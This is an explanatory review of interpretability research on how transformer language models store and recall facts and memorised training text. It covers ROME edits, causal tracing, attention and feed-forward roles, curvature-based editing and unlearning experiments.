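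Results also varied within model families. In the third test, Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention, while Llama-3.1-8B depended on early feed-forward layers. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen depended on both, and the 7-billion one gave inconsistent results. A DeepSeek model built on Llama behaved like Llama, which suggests that the pattern comes from the base model rather than DeepSeek's further training. Choe and colleagues compared feed-forward width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

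One study recommends targeting attention more than feed-forward layers when editing Qwen-based models, but none of its three tests involved editing a fact. In GPT-J, moreover, tracing results were almost useless for choosing a layer to edit.

### What a successful edit proves

ROME can easily change a model's answer by editing a layer that didn't store the original fact. It searches for an output vector that makes the rest of the network give the new answer, whether or not the edited layer held the old one. Suppose layer 5 of a model adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" whenever the text mentions the Space Needle. An edit at layer 18 that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" makes the model answer "Paris", but the weights that produced "Seattle" remain intact in layer 5.

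A successful edit therefore proves that a layer can carry a fact in a form that later layers can use, but not that the layer carried the original fact. If it proved both, the experiments on GPT-J would imply that the model had stored typical facts in almost every layer tested, from the first to the 25th. Hase and colleagues state the alternative: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

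ROME's formula isn't specific to feed-forward layers either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) successfully applies it to matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Editing a fact also changes the weights differently than learning it does. ROME adds a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer.

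Tracing comes closer to showing where a model stores what it learned, because it examines a fact learned in training. In GPT-2 XL, tracing shows that feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token carry information the model uses to answer, though part of that information could come from the subject's embedding or from earlier attention layers.

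## How attention and feed-forward layers produce a factual answer together

Causal tracing links a fact to feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject's name, but a model predicts the answer at the last token of the prompt, which can be several words later. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) investigated how the answer gets from one position to the other. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. For example, both models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

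### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it at different layers shows when information reaches the last position. The researchers stopped the last position from attending to certain earlier positions, across nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject, such as "is owned", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drops at later layers.

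The 60% drop overstates the subject's role. Both models depend on the first position of a prompt whatever token is there, and the subject often comes first. When the researchers left that position unblocked, the largest drop was 40%. Information from the relation still reached the last position earlier than information from the subject.

They describe recall as three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token, here "Music", with information about the subject.
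2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read the enriched vector and promote "Apple".

Multiplying the subject's vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The "attributes rate", which measures enrichment, is the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. It climbs through the layers to almost 50%, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL include "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, and "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" at layer 35.

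Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token cut the attributes rate by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for zeroing attention layers. When the subject is Beats Music, one of the neurons that contribute most in layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud".

The attributes rate counts loose associations the same as facts. It would count "Apple" and "iPod" even if the model had learned only that these words appear near "Beats Music", and not who owns the company.

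To measure extraction, the researchers checked whether the token that a layer's output promotes most at the last position is also the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer passed this test for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one feed-forward layer for 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Attention does more than copy the top-ranked word from the subject's vector, because the right answer ranked about 1,000th there on average. Extraction also depends on the enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to 50% when the researchers gave attention the subject's vector from an early layer.

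### Feed-forward storage and attention retrieval

The simplest interpretation of these results is that feed-forward layers store facts and attention retrieves the one needed to answer the prompt. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) supports part of this. In every language model it tested, the components that mattered were early layers at the subject's tokens and later layers at the last position. In LLaVA models, which add image input to such a language model, only the later components were active. But the early components included attention layers as well as feed-forward layers.

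Huang and colleagues show that attention can learn to use a feed-forward store with very little training. They froze a feed-forward layer that held a table of facts and trained attention on prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", where the model has to infer that the relation is nationality. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. In this model, attention combines the subject with the relation, and the feed-forward layer then looks up the answer at the last position. The order is reversed in GPT-2 XL, so even if feed-forward layers hold the facts, the lookup could happen before or after the attention step.

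The main difficulty is that attention heads seem to hold some facts themselves. Geva and colleagues combined each head's value and output matrices with the embeddings to see which tokens the head would promote after reading a given token. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, some head had the right answer among its top ten tokens for part of the subject's name. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". The calculation leaves out what feed-forward layers add, so these links must come from the attention weights and the embeddings. This agrees with the proof that value matrices can store facts. However, many links in the most active heads are pairs such as "Finland" and "Finnish", which are close to word associations.

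Another difficulty is that the contribution of early attention varies between models. Choe and colleagues found a significant contribution in the Qwen models and GPT-2 Large, but not in GPT-2 Small or Medium.

### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at extraction, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They used prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each component adds directly to the logit of each possible answer. They also split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

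Researchers found that the model reaches its answer by adding up several contributions, many of which would be wrong or inconclusive on their own. Attention heads called "subject heads" attend to the subject and promote facts about it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". "Relation heads" attend to the relation and promote many countries, whatever the subject. "Mixed heads" do both. Feed-forward layers at the last position also promote many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

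Suppose the subject adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 3 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has a logit of 6 and the other two have 3, which gives "Italy" 91% of the probability among the three. "Italy" and "Rome" would tie with the subject's contribution alone.

The clearest evidence for this account is that subject heads promote attributes the prompt didn't ask for. A head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads barely respond to the subject. Replacing the outputs of the strongest relation heads with their outputs on prompts about other subjects did not reduce performance on average.

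Simple addition can't distinguish between two attributes of the same kind, such as the city where a person was born and the city where they work. The table of facts held in attention alone has the same limit. Mixed heads may resolve some of these cases, because the relation's tokens come to carry information about the subject too. Chughtai and colleagues did not study that process rigorously. They also wrote their small dataset by hand, counted an answer as correct if it ranked among the top ten, and measured only direct effects on the output.

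Their results leave open whether subject heads store facts. These heads read a vector that early feed-forward layers have enriched. If that vector encodes "plays basketball", a head only has to link that encoding to the word "basketball". This requires one link per sport, far fewer than the one per athlete needed to store the facts themselves. The links that Geva and colleagues found without any enrichment are therefore stronger evidence that attention stores facts.

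Relations also differ in how concentrated their features are in individual attention heads. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of answers a relation allows predicts this concentration.

### A lookup with no readable steps

Even if early feed-forward layers look up the fact, it may be impossible to identify what each neuron does. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to reverse-engineer completely how Pythia 2.8B looks up an athlete's sport. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model names correctly.

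The researchers first removed as much of the model as they could. Counting layers from 0, attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a vector from which a linear map can read the athlete's sport. A single attention head in layer 16 does most of the extraction, and replacing everything from that layer onwards with a linear map built from the head's weights kept accuracy at 98%. When the researchers also fixed attention from layer 2 onwards at its mean and stopped at layer 6, accuracy was still about 85%, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common sports.

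The lookup also worked almost as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name. The model therefore retrieves the sport even without a question about it, as expected from the enrichment step.

A linear layer could not do this lookup. If "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" both score highly for basketball, then "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan" must too, because the two pairs contain the same first names and surnames. The layers have to respond to the combination of a first name and a surname. The Google DeepMind team tested two ways the layers might do this.

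In one, single neurons recognise a full name and add everything the model knows about that person. A neuron could do this by computing

ReLU(first name is Michael + surname is Jordan − 1)

which is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Three findings count against this:

- Cutting the connections between the five feed-forward layers hurt performance, so the layers build on one another's results.
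- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- Among neurons that feed the extracting head directly, typically only about 23% of the response to a specific full name arose in the neuron itself. Earlier layers had computed the rest.

Another hypothesis is that the first few layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. If so, a probe for an athlete's sport should do no better than guessing until the lookup begins, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. A looser version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, fits the data but is very hard to test.

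One neuron was partly interpretable. It fired more for baseball players, and fixing its activation at the mean raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But in Wikipedia text, it also fired on "External" in "External Links".

This outcome is less surprising because some mathematical constructions of fact-storing layers also have no neuron devoted to a single fact. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) notes that associations between directions, rather than neurons, are still stored in the weights. A diffuse lookup is therefore compatible with feed-forward storage, though not with reading the stored facts one neuron at a time. Readable steps may still exist even though none were found, and 1,500 facts with three possible answers are a small sample for five layers with about 51,000 neurons in total.

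Larger models also spread the work over several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the fewest layers that must process the subject, testing 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vector through only selected layers and gave the other layers vectors from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the other layers didn't need to process Merkel's vector.

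The shortest routes contained about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as one, and usually ended early in the network. In Qwen, 78.6% of the routes skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama, so the "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better. Each layer in this test includes both attention and feed-forward weights, so the result shows that recall takes several steps but not which kind of weights performs them.

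### Late layers that correct the prediction

By the last few layers, the model may already have an answer, and feed-forward layers there may mainly adjust it. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) argues this about the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters.

Balogh identified roles for 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Five of them fire together on about a tenth of tokens and promote "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. Ten others mostly suppress wrong candidates. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model already predicts "moon" before this layer. The five neurons push the prediction towards "the", and the remaining neurons bring it back to "moon".

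Balogh tested whether the other neurons store facts by adding up their contributions, largest first, on 160 factual prompts in 15 categories. The right answer reached the top ten for 18 prompts, or 11%. Most of those prompts had very few plausible continuations, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". The 18 included four of the ten physics prompts but none of the 15 about capitals. For one prompt, the whole model ranked "whale" first after "blue", but these neurons alone ranked it 26,557th, so the answer must have come from elsewhere.

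Balogh concludes that the layer amplifies or suppresses what is already in the residual stream. However, the test is strict, because in a model that adds up partial answers, a layer can help "Paris" outscore its main rivals even if the layer alone ranks "Paris" far outside the top ten.

Balogh also applied the knowledge-neuron method to this layer. Many of the same neurons ranked highest for nearly all of 20 different facts, and zeroing the top 20 for each fact raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. This suggests that the neurons do not store those facts, but the increase is odd because the method is meant to find neurons whose removal lowers that probability. Either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. Dai and colleagues also kept far fewer than 20 neurons per fact.

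The layer's effect on ordinary text depends on how predictable the text is. Balogh tracked seven neurons that tend to fire on predictable text. The layer raised the probability of the actual next token by 0.187 on average when none of them fired, but lowered it by 0.020 when all seven did, which Balogh describes as harmful.

A layer can lower the average probability of correct tokens and still improve the training loss. Suppose it changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.85 and 0.03. Their average falls from 0.455 to 0.44, but the average loss improves from 2.36 to 1.83 because the loss penalises very low probabilities heavily. A calibrating layer would make this kind of change, raising uncertain predictions and lowering confident ones.

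According to Balogh, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network seem to promote facts because they receive unfinished predictions, in which the right answer doesn't yet rank highly, and promoting it is the most useful thing they can do. The last layer receives a nearly complete prediction and only has to correct it if necessary. In GPT-2 small, the leading prediction was right for 37.3% of tokens before the last layer and 39.0% after it, measured with a version of the logit lens that has a fitted correction for each layer. None of the other 11 layers had a comparable group of neurons that fire together, though this comparison did not test whether those layers store facts.

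Balogh studied only one small, old model on Wikipedia text, and no one has tested the prediction that deeper models have the same structure in their last layer. The general idea of late correction has wider support. Stolfo and colleagues also found their confidence-adjusting entropy neurons in the last layer of Llama 2 7B. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that neurons that suppress tokens are most common in the final layers of every model it examined.

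That study also found that removing the last layer, including its attention, breaks the model. Losing only a small correction should do less damage. Attention heads can also make corrections. For example, *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a GPT-2 attention head that makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads do the opposite.

### Predictions for removing a layer

These accounts mostly concern different parts of the network, so several could be true of the same model. They imply the following effects of removing feed-forward layers.

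| Account | Early layers removed at the subject | Late layers removed at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers store, attention retrieves | the subject loses most of its attributes | little effect on facts |
| Partial answers add up, and both kinds of layer store | many attributes disappear, but some heads still supply answers | all answers of the right kind lose ground to other words |
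| Lookup is spread over many neurons | many facts become less certain with each layer removed | little effect on facts |
| Late layers correct a finished prediction | no specific prediction | much the same candidates lead, with different confidence |

Removing whole early layers can't show whether the feed-forward store is readable or diffuse, because the subject should lose its attributes either way. Removing a few neurons could, because this should erase one fact and leave the others intact if the store is readable, but slightly weaken many facts if it is diffuse. The results of the athlete experiments fit a diffuse store better.

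Under both addition and correction, "Italy" should keep its lead over "Spain" when a late layer is removed. The two accounts can differ over common words. If the layer mainly promotes countries, removing it should raise "the" relative to "Italy", but if it mainly pulls uncertain predictions towards common words, removing it should do the opposite. The 8-point rise in GPT-2 small fits the second account. So does the rise of "Spain" over "the" when Chen and colleagues truncated the last feed-forward layer of Pythia 1B, although truncation left part of that layer in place.

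If an answer survives the removal of a layer, that is at most weak evidence against any of these accounts. Hochman and colleagues found a second sufficient set of layers, usually deeper in the network, for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. They could not tell whether the models normally use these alternative routes, but the routes could preserve an answer when the layer that usually supplies it is removed.

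Late correction can also hide damage from removing an earlier layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) suggests that suppression neurons help explain why models partly repair themselves after an ablation. Suppose an early layer supplies 4 logits of an 8-logit lead for "Apple" over its rivals, and a late layer halves whatever lead it receives. Removing the early layer lowers the final lead from 4 logits to 2, a drop of only half what that layer supplied.

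## Which weights recite training text

The standard test of recitation is to give a model the opening of a training passage and let it continue by choosing the most probable token at every step. The model recites the passage if its continuation matches the original token for token. Many studies use an opening and a continuation of 32 tokens each.

The test is strict because a single wrong token counts as a failure. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each token right would fail on more than a quarter of 32-token continuations. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) retested passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised by Pythia models. Between 10% and 20% failed, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

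Passing the test doesn't prove that the model stored the passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked at passages that Pythia 6.9B recited even though they seemed to be very rare in its training data. About half were templates, such as program code whose variable names were already in the prompt. Others were slight variants of common texts, or patterns the model could continue, such as numbered lists. Versions of the model saved before it had trained on these passages could often produce them, or something close.

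In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families and found that recitation rates differed by up to a factor of 100 between families. The code model StarCoder recited nearly 10% of the sampled passages. In Pythia, about three-quarters of the recited passages were code or similarly structured text.

### Memorising with attention frozen

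To control what a model memorises, Huang and colleagues continued training a partly trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model on its original data, inserting new passages at regular intervals. The passages came from pages published after the original data was collected, so the model could not have seen them before. The researchers trained three versions, updating all the weights in the first, only the feed-forward layers in the second, and only attention in the third. Feed-forward layers hold 35% of this small model's weights and attention holds 17%.

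When each passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the version with frozen attention learned to recite 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the version with no frozen weights. At once in every 50,000 examples, neither partly frozen version could recite any passage. The passages this model had memorised in its original training typically appeared less often than once in 10,000 examples, and half of them appeared less than once in about 25,000.

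Huang and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers are "strictly necessary" for recitation. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that feed-forward layers can store new passages while attention keeps the patterns it learned from ordinary text. The version that could train only attention had half as many trainable weights as the other. Both versions failed at the lower rate, which suggests that changes in attention normally help.

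Another of their experiments compares the two kinds of layer more directly. They trained a control model in the same way but without the inserted passages, then ran both models on the opening of a memorised passage. At one layer at a time, they made two substitutions in the control model:

1. They gave the control's feed-forward layer the input from the memorising model, but let the control's own weights compute the output.
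2. They inserted the output of the memorising model's feed-forward layer instead.

If both substitutions make the control predict the next memorised token equally often, the layer's weights did not need to change for the model to memorise the passage. If only the inserted output works, the layer has learned something specific to the passage. The researchers ran the same test on attention layers.

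In most feed-forward and attention layers, the control's own weights reproduced more than half of the effect. They reproduced only about 30% in feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4. By this measure, both kinds of layer hold passage-specific information in the lower part of the network. But the substitutions could produce only the next token or two, and almost never four in a row, so no single layer held enough to recite a passage.

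The model also fills in much of a recited passage by ordinary prediction. The control model predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without any help. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the vectors at single positions in the opening with vectors from unrelated text. The model still produced many of the later tokens, whichever position was replaced. Some depended instead on nearby words, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one.

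### Cutting the directions that most text does not use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that recitation depends on feed-forward weights in a larger model. Its method uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research found that curvature is high around memorised examples. A model that has memorised an exact string depends on precise weight values, so a small change can stop it from reproducing the string exactly.

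That holds for a single example, but averaging over many examples reverses it. Suppose that each of 1,000 passages depends on its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for all the others. Each direction's average curvature is then 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average of 1. The shared direction is therefore 100 times flatter than a passage's own direction when measured on that passage, but ten times sharper on average. Merullo and colleagues write that the individual directions "largely cancel" in the average, but "are diluted" is more accurate, because this kind of curvature is never negative.

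They estimate the average curvature with an approximation called K-FAC and edit each matrix in four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. For a feed-forward matrix W, record the vectors that enter it and the gradients of the loss at its output.
2. Find a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and the average squared size of the entering vectors along each one, μ₁, μ₂, …. Do the same for the gradients, which gives output directions u₁, u₂, … with sizes λ₁, λ₂, ….
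3. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces, one for each pair of directions. The piece for uᵢ and vⱼ is (uᵢᵀWvⱼ)·uᵢvⱼᵀ, and its estimated curvature is λᵢ·μⱼ.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

Rank truncation keeps the pieces with the largest weights, whereas the curvature method keeps the pieces most active on ordinary text. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 5 and the second by 2. Suppose also that the average squared input on ordinary text is 0.01 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, and that the gradients are equal. If each method kept one piece, rank truncation would keep the first coordinate because 5 is larger than 2, while the curvature method would keep the second because its average squared input is 100 times as large.

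### What the edited model lost

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They kept 60% of the curvature in the two input matrices of feed-forward layers 23, 24 and 25, and left the attention weights unchanged. They chose these settings using half of a set of 1,000 memorised training passages, then tested them on the other half and on a separate set of 512 memorised historical quotations.

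The table compares their edit with rank truncation of one feed-forward layer and with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual feed-forward weights to remove.

| Edit | Training passages recited (48 tokens) | Quotations recited (8 tokens) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Rank truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
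| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit affected quotations at least as strongly as training passages, even though quotations scored higher. If the risk of a first mistake were the same at every token, the training passages' score of 3.4% over 48 tokens would mean the model had a 93% chance of getting each token right until its first mistake. For quotations, which scored 16.1% over 8 tokens, the chance would be only 80%. An early mistake usually makes the rest of a passage wrong too, so the exact score makes the edit look more thorough than it was. After "Double, double toil and trouble", the edited model repeats "toil and trouble" instead of reciting "Fire burn, and cauldron bubble", but it can still continue the preamble to the US Constitution.

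Rank truncation did almost as well as the curvature edit in this model, so the low scores alone are weak evidence that curvature identifies memorised text. The difference was larger in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after truncation.

Performance on other tasks shows more clearly how selective the edit is.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
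|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | true-or-false expressions, 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page, 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA alone, 78.0% → 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K, 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | training passages, 99.9% → 3.4% |

The two versions of TriviaQA make the most useful comparison because they differ mainly in whether the prompt contains the answer. The curvature edit lowered the score by 4 points when the answer was in the prompt and by 13 points when it was not. Removing whole feed-forward layers from Llama-2-70B had the opposite effect, lowering scores on questions about a supplied passage but not on an exam of general knowledge. The curvature edit is therefore much better evidence that some feed-forward weights have a specific role in recalling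 facts.

It also reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy barely changed for relations that appear often in the training data, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value for companies and their chief executives. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

The damage to arithmetic is harder to explain. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word until the final step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model might have memorised individual sums, or it might calculate them with precise machinery that it seldom needs for ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. A direction with low average curvature is rarely important, but it does not necessarily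 hold memorised content.

The same contrast was present before any edit. In feed-forward layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the input directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly. In the edited layers, arithmetic problems activated the flat directions more than ordinary text did, and questions with a supplied source activated the flat directions much less than memorised passages did. These differences broadly predicted which tasks the edit would damage.

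### Wrong labels in an image model

It is often unclear whether a language model's answer comes from memory or from a general rule, so Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier that had to memorise random labels. The classifier is a 12-layer transformer with 86 million parameters, trained on ImageNet photographs with 10% of the labels wrong. The edit kept 75% of the curvature in its first and last feed-forward layers.

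| Edit | Wrong training labels reproduced | Right answers for mislabelled images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Rank truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the curvature edit, the model gave the right answer for two-thirds of the mislabelled images, though it had never seen them with their right labels. It must have been able to classify them before the edit. The transformer that memorised wrong sums likewise still computed the right digit before replacing it. The curvature edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels, measured against the 77.2% that the same kind of model reached when trained without them.

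Editing two layers was enough here, whereas Dankers and Titov had to change 7 to 10 consecutive layers to undo wrong labels in language models. The two results measure different things, because disrupting the first or last step of recall can stop a model from giving a wrong label even if the layers in between still store it. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased any memories.

The edits to the language model and the image model changed only feed-forward weights. The results show that some of these weights are necessary for reciting text and reproducing wrong labels, but not whether a similar edit to attention would have worked as well.

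### Attention weights that stop recitation

Eichin and colleagues did include both kinds of layer, in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared "recited" passages, which appear more than five times in the training data, with "recollected" ones, which appear up to five times, and with control passages that the models cannot reproduce. At each saved stage of training, they simulated one update on a batch that included the passage and split its effect on the passage's loss into three factors:

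effect = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × (alignment between them)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between a passage's gradient and the update the passage causes. In plain gradient descent it would always be 1, but Pythia's optimiser rescales the step for each weight separately. In Pythia 1B, alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls.

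Of all the parts of the model, feed-forward layers contributed the most to the total for recited passages. They contributed about twice as much for both kinds of memorised passage as for the controls. Their size raises their contribution, because contributions are summed over weights and feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of the weights outside the embeddings. But size can't explain the difference from the controls, since the layers are the same size in both cases.

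Training on other text also weakened the model's memory of recited passages, mainly in the four lowest layers. That may be why a model needs to see such a passage many times. This interference affected recollected passages much less.

To test which weights matter in the finished model, the researchers added up each weight's effect on the memorised passages over training and set the most influential weights to zero. In Pythia 1B, zeroing two of every 100,000 non-embedding weights, about 16,000 in total, stopped recitation completely. The loss on control passages rose by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention layers, even though alignment had been greatest in feed-forward layers.

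The weights that change most as a model learns a passage are not necessarily the ones that recitation specifically depends on. When the researchers included embeddings in the ranking, embedding weights made up most of it, but zeroing them damaged ordinary prediction as fast as it stopped recitation.

In models with up to 1 billion parameters, zeroing a single attention head was enough to prevent most recitation. With head 0 in the first layer zeroed, the model could recite only 6 of the 64 memorised passages. This harmed performance on control passages more than removing the scattered weights did, raising loss by about 0.25, or perplexity by 28%. The researchers found no single head with this effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, but they searched only the three attention layers with the highest alignment.

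Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) had earlier found something similar in GPT-Neo 125M. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, they describe a head in one of the lowest layers that attends mainly to the rarest words in the prompt. They suggest that the model might use a "bag of its rare words" to identify a paragraph and look up the rest. Rare words cannot be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models that Huang and colleagues trained usually memorised shorter stretches of a passage when its words were in random order. Shuffling keeps the rare words but makes the rest of the text much harder to predict.

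### Bypassing attention in deep layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached a different conclusion about depth. They forced every position in one layer to attend only to itself, so the layer could not move information between positions but its output was not set to zero. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, using about 15,000 memorised passages per model family.

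Bypassing attention in an early layer made the models write nonsense. In the last quarter of the network, bypassing a single layer often reduced exact recitation sharply and barely changed scores on tests of reasoning and language. The effect was weaker in larger models. Bypassing every attention layer in the last quarter cut recitation almost to zero but lowered the other scores more than bypassing a single layer did.

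Menta and colleagues infer that attention in deep layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. But a disturbance in a deep layer passes through few later layers, so it tends to change the output only slightly. A slight change can break an exact match of 32 or 50 tokens but leave the model able to choose between two answers on a multiple-choice test. The researchers did not test feed-forward layers, where a disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect.

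*Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes the results from early and deep layers as a gap in the literature and proposes studying each form of memorisation separately to resolve it. The two sets of results could also reflect different steps of recitation. Chen, Han and Miyao replaced attention heads one at a time with the average of the other heads in the same layer. In most models, a few heads were important for reciting nearly every type of text. In the two models they examined most closely by layer, these heads were mainly in the early and middle layers. The probability of the next token rose steeply only in late layers, for both memorised and other text. Chen, Han and Miyao suggest that early layers find the memorised content and late layers turn it into a prediction.

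### How storage and triggering can come apart

Reciting training text requires both a stored continuation and a signal that retrieves it, so learning can be concentrated in feed-forward layers while removal works best in attention. In the toy case of "Nobel Peace Prize", removing the attention head that copies "Nobel" stops the model from producing "Prize", although a neuron still stores the link. Deleting the neuron would have the same effect on the output, so neither ablation alone can show which part stores the link.

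Two findings suggest that attention often triggers recitation. One head in the first layer affected dozens of unrelated passages, as one would expect if it helps the model recognise its context. A model with frozen attention could still memorise new passages, so existing heads can trigger new content.

The division is not strict. Attention layers 1 and 4 in Huang and colleagues' model had learned something specific to the passages, and in theory value matrices can store associations as well as feed-forward layers can. The single head in Pythia might also store parts of some passages, since no one has shown exactly what it computes.

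The distinction matters for attempts to make a model forget a text. Huang and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to GPT-Neo 125M, then changed the prompts slightly by starting or ending them elsewhere in the passage or by replacing a word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of 50, that the model still recited. For the altered prompts, it uses the longest match any of them produced.

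| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to lower the text's probability | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| The same, changing only 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing 0.1% of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

Much of the text was therefore still in the model, and the methods had mostly blocked one way of reaching it. The curvature edit has the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the prompts, the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

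After the BalancedSubnet edit, OLMo-2 7B responded to the openings of many memorised passages by writing "measure" over and over, but continued most ordinary prompts normally. The model must therefore still have recognised many of the passages it no longer recited.

### Why this edit hurts facts when LASER helped

LASER also removes part of a late feed-forward layer, but it made GPT-J more accurate on factual questions, especially those about rare facts. The curvature edit made OLMo-2 less accurate, with the largest drop on rare facts. Several differences between the experiments could explain these opposite results.

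LASER keeps the largest components of a matrix, even if the model rarely uses them on ordinary text. The curvature edit instead deletes whatever the model rarely uses on ordinary text, which probably includes the link between a little-known company and its chief executive.

The two studies also chose their edits for opposite purposes. LASER selects the truncation that most improves accuracy on a task, which rules out any that destroys the facts being tested. Merullo and colleagues chose the edit that best suppressed recitation without too much harm to the model's performance on ordinary text, and only then measured its effect on factual recall.

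The tests also differ. CounterFact scored only GPT-J's next token, so losing a preference for common words could raise the score even if the model's stored facts hadn't changed. On TriviaQA, a model writes out its answer, so losing that preference helps less, and the score still falls if the edit removes facts.

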